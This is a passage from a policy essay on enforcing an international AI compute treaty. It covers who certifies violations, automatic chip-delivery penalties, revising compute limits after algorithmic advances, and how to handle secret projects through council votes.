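| Setting the limit | Negotiators | Choose a number and a metric that suit its own chips | Publish each formula's effect on every state before signing |
| Revising the limit | The inspectorate and council | Veto a change | Lower the limit on a fixed schedule |
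| Certifying the facts | Inspectors, then a panel | Send better experts and press for friendly panel members | Draw the panel by lot without nationals of the accuser or accused, and pay for the accused state's expert |
| Granting a waiver | The head of the inspectorate | Threaten to oppose reappointment | Allow one term only, and no waivers after a run has started |
| Carrying out the penalty | Suppliers and their governments | Put pressure on Taiwan | Let delivery certificates expire unless inspectors renew them |
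| Adding sanctions or force | The council | Veto the measure or act alone | Exclude the accused from the vote |

The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty that gives them no vote on sanctions against themselves. They might accept having no vote on whether a meter was accurate, because the consequence of that finding is limited and known in advance.

Weaker states could also help impose the penalty. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept safety tests and audits. A treaty could likewise make access to members' markets depend on the same certificate as chip deliveries. After an American violation, American AI companies would then lose foreign customers, even if Taiwan kept shipping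 chips. Those customers would lose useful services, so their governments would face pressure to make exceptions.

### Changing a limit that carries a penalty

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the inspectorate can change a compute limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Ordinary progress doesn't require this emergency power, because a fixed schedule can keep up with it. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about 8% in thirty days. A sudden advance is harder to keep up with. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2 on its own. To offset another advance of that size, the limit would have to fall from 10^24 to about 1.4 ×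 10^23 FLOP.

With an automatic penalty, lowering the limit after an advance could turn an approved run into a violation overnight. The treaty could instead require developers to stop any run above the new limit within 48 hours and penalise only runs that continue past that deadline. The inspectorate would still use judgment to decide that an advance had occurred, but no state would be penalised for starting a run that was legal at the time.

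For slower revisions, the Montreal Protocol on ozone offers an alternative to the great-power veto. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the change binds everyone after about six months, though members have always agreed by consensus. The same rule would give countries such as Kenya some influence over AI limits, but the United States or China might leave the treaty if other states outvoted it on the size of its own training runs.

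### Punishing paperwork while politics handles the worst cases

Of the ten violations, none of those most closely connected to danger carries an automatic penalty. Critics could fairly complain that the regime would cut off a small country's chips over a missing form while the great powers spent a year arguing about a secret superintelligence project. Small automatic penalties might even make the council less likely to take further action. If a state refused to admit inspectors to a suspicious site and its chip deliveries stopped, council members could claim that they had already responded.

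Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that traditional regulation can control frontier AI development, partly because verification problems make enforcement fundamentally different from enforcement for earlier dual-use technologies. If he is right, inspectors would also struggle to certify compute totals, and missed filings would make up an even larger share of the violations caught automatically.

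Defenders of automatic rules can answer that a large secret project would probably have to break several of the smaller rules too, because the government would need to divert or hide thousands of chips, leave them off the register or keep inspectors away. American prosecutors convicted Al Capone of tax evasion in 1931 without having to prove his violent crimes. Inspectors could similarly establish that a state was hiding 5,000 chips without proving what it wanted them for, and deliveries would stop while the council considered the rest. The gravest accusations can also lead to military force, which a faulty meter should never be able to trigger.

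This answer works well for large training runs but poorly for research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different kind of AI. They wouldn't need a registered cluster or a chip transfer, so the automatic rules might never apply to them. Finding them would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence, and punishing the state would require a vote.

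The complaint about paperwork is easier to answer, because the suspension ends when the form arrives and states without large clusters can be exempt. A more serious unfairness is that a government searching hard for illegal clusters will find more of them than one that doesn't look. Fist and colleagues argue that AI policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious countries. By that standard, a cluster that a government itself finds and reports shouldn't count against it.

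To keep members from treating the small penalty as the whole response, the treaty could also require the council to meet within two weeks if a state is still refusing an inspection after 90 days without deliveries. The council would have to hold a recorded public vote on further measures, though members could still vote to do nothing.
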